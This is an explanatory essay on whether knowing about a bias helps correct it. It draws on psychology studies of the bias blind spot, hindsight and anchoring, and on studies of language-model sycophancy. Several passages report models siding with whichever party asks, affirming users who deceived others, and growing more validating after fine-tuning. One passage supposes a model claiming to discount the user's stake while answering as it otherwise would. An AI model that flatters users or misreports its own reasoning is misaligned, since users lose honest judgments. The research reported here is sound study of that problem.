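# Whether knowing about a systematic bias helps an agent correct it

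## What would it take to correct a bias one knows about?

A systematic bias is an error that leans in one direction across many judgments. Averaging many judgments cancels out random error, which falls on both sides of the truth, but it doesn't remove the bias. Both people and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have such biases. A person can learn about their own from a textbook or a colleague, and a model can be told about its own in a line of text. Psychologists have studied for decades whether this knowledge improves people's judgment, and AI researchers have more recently studied the same question in models.

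Suppose a lawyer puts her client's chance of winning at 60% when the true chance is 50%. Lawyers tend to err in that direction. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American litigators to pick a case heading for trial, name the minimum outcome they would count as a win, and estimate their chance of doing at least that well. The ABA Journal reported in *Lawyers--Especially Men--May Be Too Optimistic About Case Outcomes, Survey Says* that when the cases ended, 32% of the lawyers had met their goal, 24% had beaten it and 44% had fallen short. A well-calibrated group would therefore have estimated its chances at about 56% on average. The lawyers' estimates were higher, and those with more years of practice were no better calibrated.

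A chatbot can err by siding with whoever is asking. A 15-year-old describes getting angry at a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner, asks who was in the wrong, and reads that the teenager was not. The mother describes the same evening and reads that she was not either. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, use this quarrel to illustrate a test of four widely used models. They took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, and gave each model both sides of every conflict, one at a time. DeepSeek's model cleared both parties in 82.3% of the pairs when the researchers reached it through its API, the connection that software developers use. On DeepSeek's public chat site the figure was 43.0%. (A quarrel may have no guilty party, of course, and the models could answer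 only "at fault" or "not at fault". But the forum had blamed one side in each of these.)

Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with, flatter or side with its user regardless of merit, is common. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

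Debiasing is any attempt to reduce a systematic bias in judgment or behavior. Debiasing a person usually means talking to them, teaching them or changing how they work. The two main ways to debias a language model are changing the text it is given and fine-tuning it. That text includes the prompt, which the model receives and responds to, and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the developer places before the prompt. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. A change to the weights applies in every conversation, whereas text in a prompt applies only while that prompt is in use.

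Instructions and fine-tuning can both add bias as well as remove it. Klem and Peters found more sycophancy on the public chat sites than through the API for three of the four models. They suspect that instructions asking for a warm and supportive tone are partly to blame, though they cannot show this with their design. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks a small open model, SmolLM3, through its training. When the Reddit forum had judged a poster at fault, 14.4% of the untuned model's usable replies validated the poster. After fine-tuning on example answers, the share was 62.0%. Only about a third of the untuned model's replies were usable, so the 14.4% figure is uncertain, but the gap is wide.

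Information about a bias is different from an instruction or procedure for correcting it. "You tend to agree with users" gives a model information about itself. "Do not flatter the user" is an instruction, which a model could follow well or badly without any information about its own record. Deleting every hint of which side the user is on from the question is a procedure, and it would work even on a model that had no information about sycophancy.

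Part of the interest in models comes from AI safety. Some proposals for safe systems rely on an agent that treats its own judgment as possibly skewed and therefore accepts correction from the people responsible for it, a disposition researchers call corrigibility. These proposals work only if knowing about a flaw changes what the agent does, but it is not obvious that such knowledge has this effect.

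### Four things an agent may know

"Knowing about a bias" can mean at least four things. The lawyer may know that lawyers in general overrate their cases. She may know that she does it herself. She may know that she is doing it now, with this client. And she may know how far off she is, and in which direction.

These require different evidence. She could learn the general fact in an afternoon by reading Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues. To find out whether she shares the tendency, she would need to compare a record of her own forecasts with what happened, and the record would have to be fairly long if she also wanted to measure the tendency's size. Even with a perfect record, if she overrates some claims and judges others correctly, she would still have to work out which kind the current claim is.

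People can accept that a bias exists without believing that it affects them. In one experiment in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) warned students that an irrelevant number in their heads could sway their next estimate. Afterwards, the students believed that such numbers sway people but hardly believed that the number had swayed them. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) observe in *Cognitive debiasing 2* that physicians who are aware that biases affect clinical judgment may similarly not believe that they are vulnerable. Psychologists call the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people the bias blind spot.

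People who accept that they have a bias may still be unable to tell whether it affected a particular judgment. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) describes a hypothetical law partner, Ms. Green, who interviews a young African American attorney, finds him arrogant and not especially brilliant, and argues against hiring him. Afterwards she wonders whether his race shaped her impression. Ms. Green may know the research on racial bias and accept that it applies to her, but she still can't tell whether this candidate was arrogant, because she can't tell from her impression what produced it.

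A language model could be in much the same position. Its training text may well include articles about sycophancy, so it may be able to describe the tendency fluently, and a system prompt can add that this particular model has it. But users are often right, and when the model is about to agree with one, nothing in either text shows whether it is agreeing because the user's facts support the view or because the user holds it.

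### Noticing, wanting, measuring, adjusting

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described what a person needs in order to correct "mental contamination", their term for unconscious or uncontrollable mental processes that lead to judgments, feelings or actions the person does not want. The person must be aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over the response to adjust it. Wilson and colleagues restate these four conditions in the 1996 paper. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) gives nearly the same list. It differs mainly by starting one step earlier, with a person who is motivated and able to look for a bias.

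People easily miss a bias because its influence does not feel like an influence. Wilson and colleagues had some students copy down an ID number before estimating how many physicians the local phone book listed. Students who never saw a number guessed 219 on average, while those who saw one and reported that it had no effect on them guessed 365. People who don't notice the influence see nothing to correct, so the bias remains in their answer.

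The lawyer may notice her optimism and prefer to keep it. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues quote an older observation that lawyers need to feel and show overconfidence to win and keep clients. Training can similarly work against correction in a model. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers optimize models toward what users prefer in the moment, so users' positive feedback can directly amplify sycophancy. Wanting to be accurate is also not enough. When Wilson and colleagues promised dinner for two to whichever student came closest to the true number of physicians, they found no sign that the prize reduced the irrelevant number's effect on the estimates.

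To correct a bias, an agent also has to know its direction. The large number on the slip raised people's estimates, but the researchers told one group of students, falsely, that large numbers lower estimates. That group's average was 641, against averages between 487 and 539 in three groups who had heard the truth. No two groups differed reliably, but the misinformed group did differ reliably from the other three combined. The misinformed students apparently acted on the warning by raising their estimates, which added to the bias.

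The size of a bias is the hardest part to correct for, because a person cannot observe it. Some students gave an estimate, then heard the correct warning and had a chance to revise. They knew to lower their estimates but had to guess by how much, and their average, which started at 745, did not fall far enough. Wilson and colleagues argue that people in this position rely on their own theories about how susceptible they are, and these students underestimated their susceptibility.

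Finally, a person may know all of this and still be unable to act on it. Croskerry and colleagues note that a clinician who sees the potential for bias in a situation may still be unable to stop believing that the biased judgment is right. A model could plausibly fail in the same way, by writing that it will disregard the user's stake and then giving the verdict it would have given anyway.

A failure at any one of these points leaves some or all of the bias in place, or replaces it with a different error. But these conditions apply only to an agent that has already been influenced and must adjust its judgment using only its knowledge of the bias. A bias can also be reduced in other ways. Wilson and colleagues found that students who knew a lot about the question were less susceptible to the irrelevant number, presumably because they could recall an answer instead of constructing one. If a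 procedure keeps the influence out, nobody has to estimate its size.

Results on warnings look inconsistent. Econlib (2010) reprints a passage from Wilson and Brekke's 1994 article that surveys studies in which people were made aware of a bias. Awareness removed the bias in some studies, but in others people adjusted too little, too much, or not at all. One would expect all four results if people were guessing at the size of a bias they cannot observe.

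### The arithmetic of subtracting a bias

A judgment can be modeled as the truth plus a bias *b* plus random noise. An agent that knows about the bias subtracts its own estimate of it, *c*. The noise averages out, so the correction changes the average error from *b* to *b* − *c*. When *b* is positive, this brings the average judgment closer to the truth only if *c* is between 0 and 2*b*.

The lawyer says 60% when the truth is 50%, so *b* is 10 points. If she takes off 6, she says 54% and is only 4 points too high. If she takes off 25, she says 35% and is 15 points too low, so her client would have been better served by her original optimism. Overcorrection means adjusting by more than the size of the bias, so that the error changes direction. Mild overcorrection still helps, because taking off 15 leaves her 5 points too low, half her original error. Taking off more than 20 makes her estimate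 worse than leaving it alone.

The same expression covers the other failed corrections that Petty and colleagues describe. If there was no bias, *b* is 0, the safe range is empty, and any adjustment creates an error. If the agent is wrong about the bias's direction, *c* is negative and the adjustment adds to the bias. An agent that has heard only that it is biased, without a figure, cannot tell which of these situations it is in.

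Because judgments are noisy, a correction that improves them on average will make some individual ones worse. On a pessimistic day the lawyer might have said 48%, and subtracting 10 points would move her estimate further from 50%. She can accept that because the correction makes her estimates more accurate over many cases.

A worse problem arises when the bias varies from case to case. Suppose half of the lawyer's cases are contract disputes, which she judges correctly, and half are injury claims, which she overrates by 20 points. Her average bias is 10 points. She learns this correct figure and subtracts 10 points from every forecast. The table shows the results of subtracting this and other amounts.

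| Points subtracted from every case | Error in contract disputes | Error in injury claims | Average error | Average size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +20 | +10 | 10 |
| 6 | −6 | +14 | +4 | 10 |
| 10 | −10 | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| 25 | −25 | −5 | −15 | 15 |

Subtracting 10 makes her average error zero, but every forecast is then 10 points off, and the average miss was already 10 before the correction. Subtracting any uniform amount between 0 and 20 leaves the average size of the error unchanged and only moves error from the injury clients to the contract clients. Someone who minds large misses more than small ones could still prefer subtracting 10, because it eliminates the 20-point errors and reduces the average squared error from 200 to 100. The remaining 100 comes from the difference between the two kinds of case, and no uniform subtraction can remove it.

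Case-level error is how far a single judgment lies from what it would have been without the biasing influence. Average bias is the mean of these deviations across many judgments, counting their direction. Because errors in opposite directions can cancel, average bias can be zero while individual judgments are still wrong. A study that reports only the average can therefore show a complete correction even if nobody's answer improved.

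Removing a bias can also fail to improve accuracy when the judgment is a yes or a no. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether they behaved badly, and 50 of them did. A chatbot that clears everyone makes 50 mistakes, all in the askers' favor. If it learns that it is sycophantic and responds by blaming half of the askers at random, it will on average clear 25 people who were at fault and blame 25 who were not. It no longer favors the askers, but it still makes an average of 50 mistakes.

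Measures of sycophancy can miss a bias in the opposite direction. Klem and Peters count a pair of answers as morally sycophantic when the model clears both sides of a quarrel, so a model that always blamed both sides would score zero. They read DeepSeek's lower rate on its chat site as a sign of steadier moral judgment. They may be right, but a greater readiness to blame both sides would also lower the rate.

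Sycophancy probably varies in this way. *SyPS* (2026), a study of how models react to the wording of a request, found that how sycophantic they were depended on social cues from the user, such as confidence, distress or a wish for validation. A fixed discount on agreement would then be too small for a distressed user and too large for one who asks neutrally and is right.

The agent needs an estimate of the bias in the case at hand. This is very hard for a person to get, since Ms. Green cannot interview the same candidate again without seeing him. For a model, it is sometimes easy. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), seven models judged the same actions and opinions twice, once as independent evaluators and once in reply to the user, and their replies to the user shifted toward agreement or toward taking no stance. The difference between the two answers gives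 a rough value of *b* for that question.

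## Can people tell that they are biased?

If a person cannot repeat a judgment without the influence that may have biased it, she has to rely on her own sense of whether it affected her. Most psychologists who have tested that sense asked people how biased they are compared with others. A few measured how much a bias affected each person and then asked that person about it, and their results are more encouraging about people's ability to recognize their own bias.

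Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight well-documented biases. These included the self-serving tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances, and reactive devaluation, thinking less of a proposal because the other side in a negotiation made it. The descriptions used "effect" or "tendency" instead of "bias". After reading each description, the students rated how much they showed the tendency and how much the average American did, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly). On average, they rated themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

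Stanford students may have some grounds for thinking that they reason better than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank but remained, with average ratings of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates. It was statistically reliable for four of the eight biases. The students also rated themselves on procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy, which is the habit of underestimating how long one's own work will take. People usually notice these failings, and the students did not claim to be better than their classmates on them.

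A third survey, of 76 travelers at San Francisco's airport, covered 16 biases. The travelers thought they were less prone than other travelers to the eight biases that people seldom notice in themselves, and about equally prone to the eight that people do eventually notice. But the seldom-noticed biases also tended to be the embarrassing ones, so the survey cannot show whether the travelers failed to see their biases or were flattering themselves. Pronin and her coauthors acknowledged this overlap and argued that the two properties reinforce each other, since people work to eliminate an embarrassing fault once they can see it.

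Most members of a group cannot be less biased than its typical member. If most of them say they are, some must be wrong, though any one of them could be right.

### Denying a bias after reading about it

In their next study, Pronin and colleagues tested people for a bias and then told them about it. They asked 91 Stanford students to rate themselves against other Stanford students on three good traits (dependability, objectivity and consideration for others) and three bad ones (snobbery, deceptiveness and selfishness). Overall, 79 rated themselves better than average. On the next page, all the students read that 70 to 80% of people do this and that psychologists call it the better-than-average effect. The researchers then asked them how ratings from the most accurate and objective measures available would compare with the ones they had just given themselves.

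Only 19 of the 79, or 24%, accepted that they had rated themselves too favorably. Another 63% stood by their ratings, and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some of those who stood by their ratings were presumably right. But if the 91 students were typical of Stanford students, only about 45 could have been better than the median student, so at least about 34 of the 79 claims were wrong.

In the last study, people judged their own bias and someone else's on the same evidence. Pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence, in which they matched strangers' photographs to their self-descriptions. The experimenter then told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had scored at the 80th percentile, and told the other that they had scored at the 30th. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score rated the test as more valid than the partner did. All the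 students then read about people's tendency to trust tests they do well on, looked at both partners' scores and ratings, and judged how much each partner's score had influenced that partner's opinion of the test. On a scale from 1 to 7, students in those 15 pairs rated the influence at 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves, on average.

The students rated their own bias at 3.57, so they acknowledged a fair amount of influence. The gap between self and partner ratings also came almost entirely from students with high scores, who rated their partner's bias at 5.00 and their own at 3.67. Students with low scores saw about the same bias in both. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence for a blind spot than the surveys are.

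These studies were small, with 24 to 91 participants each. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the surveys and the better-than-average study with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States, and registered their plans before collecting the data. They found a standardized gap of 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.33), meaning that the average gap between ratings of others and of oneself was about as large as the spread of that gap from person to person. The original figure was 0.86.

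The denials also appeared in replications. After reading about the better-than-average effect, 79% of 43 Hong Kong students and 82% of 621 Americans did not accept that they had rated themselves too favorably. These percentages include people who had never claimed to be better than average and so had less bias to admit. The Hong Kong participants came from a social psychology class and already knew about biases in judgment, yet they rated themselves as less biased than their fellow students.

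Chandrashekar and colleagues did not replicate one of the original findings. They found that people also claim to be less prone than others to procrastination and the other two everyday failings, with a standardized gap of 0.34. The original sample was probably too small to detect this gap. It was still clearly smaller than the gap for biases, as Pronin and colleagues had predicted.

Researchers have found the bias blind spot for more than 50 biases, and in China, Japan, the Middle East and Europe as well as the United States, according to APS Observer's *Why the Bias Blind Spot Matters and How to Reduce It*.

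### Looking inward

The leading explanation is the introspection illusion, which means trusting introspection to reveal influences that it cannot reveal. Suppose someone asks a manager whether a candidate's good looks affected her opinion of him. She searches her memory for a thought such as "he is handsome, so he must be capable", finds none, and concludes that his looks made no difference. But good looks usually influence people without leaving such a thought behind, so she would have found none either way. She cannot search a colleague's memory, so she judges him by what he does. If he keeps recommending handsome candidates, she concludes that he is biased.

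In *The Introspection Illusion*, Pronin (2009) uses an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson to illustrate how confidently people can misread themselves. Students watched an interview with an instructor who had an unfamiliar foreign accent. He behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his accent more pleasant, but they did not realize that his manner had affected their opinion of it. They even claimed that the accent had made them like or dislike him.

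People cannot see into other minds, and this alone would lead them to judge themselves and others differently. Pronin argues that people also give less weight to another person's thoughts even when they have access to them. For example, if a colleague sincerely reports that a candidate's looks never crossed his mind, a manager may still weigh this against his record of recommendations, although she accepts the same kind of report from herself.

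Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, tested this account by asking people to judge either their own or others' susceptibility to bias, and to report how they made the judgment. People judging themselves said they relied more on looking for biased thoughts and motives, while people judging others said they relied more on how people generally behave.

If misplaced trust in introspection causes the blind spot, undermining that trust should shrink it. Knowt's *The Introspection Illusion*, a set of study notes, describes an experiment in which Pronin and Kugler had students read an article, "Unaware of Our Unawareness", about how much of human behavior is automatic. Afterwards these students showed no blind spot. But the experiment measured how biased students thought they were compared with others, and did not test whether they had become any less prone to the biases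 themselves.

A later test of the mechanism gave it only limited support. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) asked 404 people Pronin and Kugler's questions about strategy. Participants said they relied more on behavior than on introspection when judging both themselves and others. This preference was stronger when they judged others, as predicted, but the difference was small. Both studies also depend on people's own accounts of how they reached a judgment, which is a problem because the theory holds that such accounts are unreliable.

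### Does a smaller blind spot mean better judgment?

In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich tested whether more intelligent people see their own biases more clearly, and whether people who see their biases commit them less. According to Mandel and colleagues' summary, people with higher scores on several measures of ability and thinking style, including self-reported college entrance scores, had larger blind spots about their own biases. West and his coauthors also gave people tasks that bring out classic biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. People with small blind spots were generally no less prone to these biases than people with large ones.

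More able people might be right to think they are less biased, in which case their larger blind spots would not be an error. Mandel and colleagues examined this using an ability test instead of self-reported scores. More able people again tended to have larger blind spots, though the correlation was only 0.20 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). They were also less prone to three of the six biases measured, but this did not explain their higher opinion of themselves. People who thought they were especially resistant to a given bias showed it as strongly as everyone else, except in the case of the halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality influence judgments of other qualities. There, people with larger blind spots were less biased.

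These comparisons could miss a modest link between self-knowledge and bias. Each participant saw only one version of each task, for example either a high or a low number before making an estimate. The researchers could therefore see the bias clearly by comparing the two groups, but could only roughly estimate how biased each person was.

*Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) presents a questionnaire that measures the blind spot in individuals. It describes 14 biases, and people rate how much they and the average American show each one, from 1 to 7. Their score is the average American's rating minus their own, averaged over the 14 biases. Among 661 Americans recruited online, the mean score was 1.48. About 85% had a noticeable blind spot, and only one person reliably rated themselves as more biased than others. In an earlier sample, scores from two tests eight days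 apart had a correlation of 0.80, so the questionnaire seems to measure a fairly stable trait.

The bias blind spot is distinct from poor judgment. Scopelliti and colleagues gave 100 people a six-part test of decision-making competence, which covers skills such as ignoring money already spent and applying the rules of probability. Blind spot scores did not reliably correlate with any part. People who did better on another test, of resisting tempting but wrong answers, tended to have smaller blind spots. That correlation was weak, and it ran opposite to the pattern that West and his coauthors found. So the relation to ability is weak, and its direction varies with the test and the sample.

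People who scored high on the trait rated themselves further above average at easy things, such as using a computer mouse, but also further below average at hard ones, such as juggling. Simple vanity doesn't seem to explain this, because it should have raised both ratings. The pattern makes more sense if these people consider only their own ability, and forget that nearly everyone can use a mouse and hardly anyone can juggle.

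Listening to others may help people correct a bias they underrate in themselves, but Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with larger blind spots, who see themselves as less biased relative to others, gave less weight to advice. They asked 178 people to guess the weight of 30 household objects from pictures, showed them another guess for each object, and let them revise. People whose blind spot scores were one standard deviation above average moved only about 16% of the way toward the other guess, compared with about 22% for those one standard deviation below average, so both groups gave the advice little weight.

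The researchers also tested whether a blind spot interferes with learning. Some of the 297 participants read a short article describing the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining behavior by a person's character when the situation would explain it. The article advised them to consider the situation. Others read an unrelated article. Those who read about the error then made fewer such errors on nine questions, but the benefit was smaller for people with larger blind spots and was not reliable for those with the largest. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that a blind spot may make bias harder to reduce.

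Another possible explanation is that people with large blind spots benefited less from the article because they had less to correct. In the study's regression, each additional point of blind spot was associated with about 14% fewer errors among people who had not read the article, but the size of the blind spot made no difference among those who had. People with large blind spots therefore seem to have been partly right that they were less prone to this bias than others.

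### How much of the gap comes from the question?

Mandel and colleagues suggest that the way researchers ask the question produces some of the blind spot. Participants read that psychologists have found a certain tendency in people, so they give a high rating when asked how much the average person shows it. The description implies nothing definite about any one participant, so they have more freedom in rating themselves. This could produce a gap between the two ratings even in people who have no illusions about themselves.

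If the explanation is right, self-ratings should vary more from person to person than ratings of others, and more people should rate others above the midpoint of the scale than rate themselves above it. Mandel and colleagues found both patterns in two experiments with 1,057 people in total. In the first, 74% of participants rated others above the midpoint and 50% rated themselves above it. They conclude that this explanation had more support than the other two they tested, superior ability and introspection.

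The evidence is less decisive than this ranking suggests, because a real blind spot would also make people rate others as more biased than themselves. Two earlier results are hard to explain by wording alone. Chandrashekar and colleagues described everyday failings as well as biases, and the gap between ratings of others and of oneself was larger for the biases. In the test-score experiment, students rated a particular partner whose score and opinion they could see, so they did not have to infer that person's bias from a statement about people in general.

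The choice of comparison probably matters as well. The table shows the average gap between ratings of others and of oneself in six samples.

| Sample | Whom people compared themselves with | Scale | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronin and colleagues, first survey | Average American | 1 to 9 | 1.44 |
| Pronin and colleagues, second survey | Average classmate | 1 to 9 | 0.80 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, Hong Kong students | Average student at their university | 1 to 9 | 0.75 |
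| Chandrashekar and colleagues, largest American sample | Average American | 1 to 9 | 1.80 |
| Scopelliti and colleagues, 661 Americans | Average American | 1 to 7 | 1.48 |
| Mandel and colleagues, first experiment | Average survey respondent | 1 to 7 | 0.53 |

The gap is roughly twice as large, or more, when people compare themselves with the average American rather than with a classmate, a fellow student or another survey respondent. The last two rows are especially informative because Mandel and colleagues took their 14 descriptions from Scopelliti and colleagues. The samples differed in other ways, so the comparison group may not explain the whole difference.

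People also see those they know well as less biased than average. In the first Stanford survey, students rated one of their parents as less biased than the average American on all eight items, and did not rate themselves as less biased than that parent on any of them. Introspection cannot explain this, since nobody can look inside a parent's mind. The measured blind spot may therefore partly reflect a low opinion of an abstract average person. But some of it does seem to concern the self, because a gap remains even when people compare themselves with classmates.

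### Partial awareness

In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice their biases more directly than by asking them to compare themselves with others. In two studies, 727 people did tasks that each induced one of 11 classic biases, including anchoring and the halo effect, and then reported whether and how they thought each bias had influenced them. Across the tasks, these reports correlated with the actual influence at between 0.3 and 0.45. Many participants were almost perfectly aware of how the biases had affected them, while others were much less aware.

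Morris and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that people are inherently unaware of their biases. It does rule out complete unawareness, but a correlation of 0.3 to 0.45 means that the reports account for only about 9 to 20% of the variation in actual influence. Some of the accuracy could also come from general knowledge. A person who correctly believes that first impressions are powerful and another influence is weak could report accurately on both without having noticed either.

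People can partly track their biases and still wrongly believe they are less biased than others, because their reports can correlate with the true biases even when every report is too low. Suppose three influences shift a typical person's estimates by 10, 20 and 40 points, and she reports shifts of 5, 10 and 20. Her reports correlate perfectly with the true shifts, although each is half the true size. If she assumes that other people shift by the full 10, 20 and 40 points, she will consider herself less biased than they are in all three cases.

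Such reports could still be useful. If she subtracted the shifts she reported, her errors would fall to 5, 10 and 20 points. Every correction would be too small, but the corrections would be larger where the bias is larger, which would avoid the problem the lawyer had when she took the same number of points off every forecast. The gain would be smaller, and some corrections would increase the error, if the reports were as loosely related to the truth as those Morris and colleagues found.

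The two kinds of study also test different knowledge. Morris and colleagues asked people about tasks they had just done, whereas the surveys were about a general tendency. A person might notice that a number swayed her a minute ago without thinking that numbers generally sway her. She might also miss the influence at the time, like the students who denied that an ID number had swayed their estimates.

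The people in the 2025 study whose reports were nearly perfect could probably be trusted when they said that something had not influenced them. Morris and colleagues identified these people by measuring the influence separately. Most people have no such measurement of their own judgments, so they cannot easily tell whether their own reports are accurate.

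## Does telling people about a bias reduce it?

People who cannot detect a bias in themselves can still learn about it from someone else. Forewarning means telling them before they make the judgment the bias affects. It takes almost no effort, and it should prevent the error if the only cause is that people don't know about the bias.

A good test of a warning compares three groups: people not exposed to the biasing influence, people exposed to it without a warning, and people exposed to it after a warning. The size of the bias is the difference between the first two groups' answers. If the warning works, the third group's answers should be closer to the first group's. Psychologists have run such experiments on hindsight, first impressions and anchoring, and the warnings removed little or none of the bias.

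### Hindsight and first impressions

After an event, people tend to think it was easier to predict than it was. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review article, gives the example of a manager who hires someone whom the company fires a year later. Senior managers look into the hiring, find several warning signs, and give the manager a poor annual evaluation for having missed them. They are judging the decision using facts the manager did not have at the time.

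In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, Fischhoff (1976) looked for the same error with general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. In the last of three experiments, 109 volunteers saw 27 questions with the correct answer circled and stated how likely they would have thought each answer was if they had not been shown which was right. Fischhoff compared their responses with those of 68 people from the previous experiment, who had not seen the answers.

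One group of volunteers received only the task instructions. Another also read that their responses were extremely important and that they should pay as much attention as they could. A third group read a long warning about what Fischhoff called the "I-knew-it-all-along" effect. In its example, people who had seen the answer claimed they would have given it a probability of 0.60, while people who had not seen it gave it 0.50. The warning explained that people who know the right answer find it hard to imagine believing the wrong one. It suggested thinking about how the wrong answer might also have made sense, and cautioned against overcorrecting.

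| Group | People | Average probability given to correct answers | Average probability given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not see the answers | 68 | 0.526 | 0.479 |
| Saw the answers | 39 | 0.622 | 0.396 |
| Saw the answers and an appeal to try hard | 34 | 0.618 | 0.407 |
| Saw the answers and the warning | 36 | 0.631 | 0.403 |

People who saw the answers overestimated how much they would have known by about 10 percentage points, and the averages showed no sign that warning them about the bias helped. The groups were small, so Fischhoff could have missed a modest benefit, and he let the volunteers choose their session instead of assigning them at random.

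The warning included much of what a person needs to correct the bias. It gave the direction and an example of 10 points, which was close to the true average. If the volunteers had subtracted 10 points from each probability they had in mind for a correct answer, their average bias would have nearly disappeared. But they could not have known that the example was typical, and the correction would have been wrong for many individual questions. Nearly everyone knows that Snow White met seven dwarfs, so seeing that answer hardly changed what people thought they would have said. Far fewer know that Aladdin was Chinese. In Fischhoff's second experiment, people who had not seen this answer gave it an average probability of 0.134, while people who had seen it claimed they would have given it 0.321.

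Fischhoff suggests that people who learn a fact immediately fit it into everything else they know about the subject. They usually do not notice this and cannot easily undo it. His second experiment also tested people's memory for answers from about an hour earlier. People who had not seen the correct answers remembered 66% of their own responses, compared with 53% for those who had. In the second group, 72% of the memory errors made people look more knowledgeable than they had been. People who are warned about this learn that their memory is probably too flattering, but the warning does not bring back what they originally thought.

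The same failure could affect a court's verdict. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment about a city that had taken no precautions against a flood. Among people who judged the risk without knowing what happened, 76% thought a flood so unlikely that the city needed no precautions. Among those who knew the flood had come, 57% found the city legally negligent. Another group also knew about the flood but was explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% of them found the city negligent.

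Warnings about first impressions have been no more effective. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, found that an instructor's warm or cold manner in an interview changed students' opinions of his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Wetzel, Wilson and Kort (1981), in *The Halo Effect Revisited: Forewarned Is Not Forearmed*, found that warning people about the effect did not prevent it. A student who has watched only the warm interview cannot compare her impression of the accent with the one she would have formed from the cold interview.

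### Anchoring

Wilson and colleagues divided 408 students into nine groups to test whether the wording or timing of a warning affected how well it worked. Seven groups each received a different warning, and two received none. All the students estimated the number of local physicians. Before estimating, everyone except a control group copied down an ID number and compared it with the number of physicians.

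Students who got the vaguest warning read that a number in people's heads can influence their later answers, and that they should be careful not to let this happen. Two other warnings also described the direction of the influence, correctly in one case and incorrectly in the other. The most specific warning included the correct direction and identified the ID number as a possible influence. Some students read it before they saw the number. Others read it after copying the number down, after comparing the number with the number of physicians, or after making their estimate, which they could then revise.

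Every group that had copied an ID number gave reliably higher estimates than the control group. None of the warned groups differed reliably from the group that copied the number without a warning. Even the three groups that learned the correct direction before making the comparison gave average estimates more than twice the control group's.

Unlike Fischhoff's volunteers, the students responded to the warnings, but they adjusted too little or, after the false warning, in the wrong direction. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, though Wilson and colleagues doubt this because the answers were anonymous.

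The warnings also did little to convince the students that the number had swayed them personally. On a scale where 5 meant no effect, they rated its influence at 5.23 on their own answers and 5.53 on other people's. Which warning they had read affected their ratings for other people but had no detectable effect on their ratings for themselves.

Some psychologists expected warnings to work better on anchors that people come up with themselves. Someone asked when vodka freezes may start from the freezing point of water, which she knows is too high, and work downward until she reaches a temperature that seems plausible. If she stops too early, advice to keep going should help. But if she is asked whether the telephone was invented before or after 1920, the question supplies the anchor, and the date may bring to mind facts that make a year near 1920 seem likely. Advice to adjust further would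 not help then, because she would still be reasoning from a skewed selection of facts.

Some evidence supported this distinction. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich reported that people who described how they reached an estimate mentioned adjusting only when they had generated the anchor themselves. In *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005), Epley and Gilovich then tested whether warnings and cash incentives made people adjust further. As they had predicted, both did when people had generated the anchor themselves, but not when the researchers had supplied it.

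Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, proposed a different explanation, that people need to know which way to adjust. Suppose someone must estimate the number of hairs on a buffalo after considering the figure 500,000. She guesses 520,000, then learns that she will be paid for accuracy. She may worry that she has already gone too far, or in the wrong direction, and move back toward 500,000. If the figure had been 10, she would have known to go up and might well have kept going. When she picks her own anchor, such as the freezing point of water, she usually knows which way to adjust because that is why she chose it.

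In experiments, Simmons and colleagues found that giving people a reason to be accurate moved their estimates further from supplied anchors only when they were certain which direction to adjust. The experiments concerned motivation, not warnings, but advice to adjust further should have the same limitation, because a person who doesn't know whether the true answer is above or below the anchor can't act on that advice.

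Both explanations imply that a warning should help with the vodka question, but larger studies have not confirmed this. Epley and Gilovich's 2005 warning experiment had only 48 participants. Smith and Norris repeated it with 599 people in three samples in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors* (2019). They told some participants about a real estate agent who relies too much on the price of the last house she assessed, and asked them not to do the same. With self-generated anchors, the warning slightly increased adjustment in one sample, made no difference in another and reduced adjustment in the third. With supplied anchors, it had no detectable effect in any sample.

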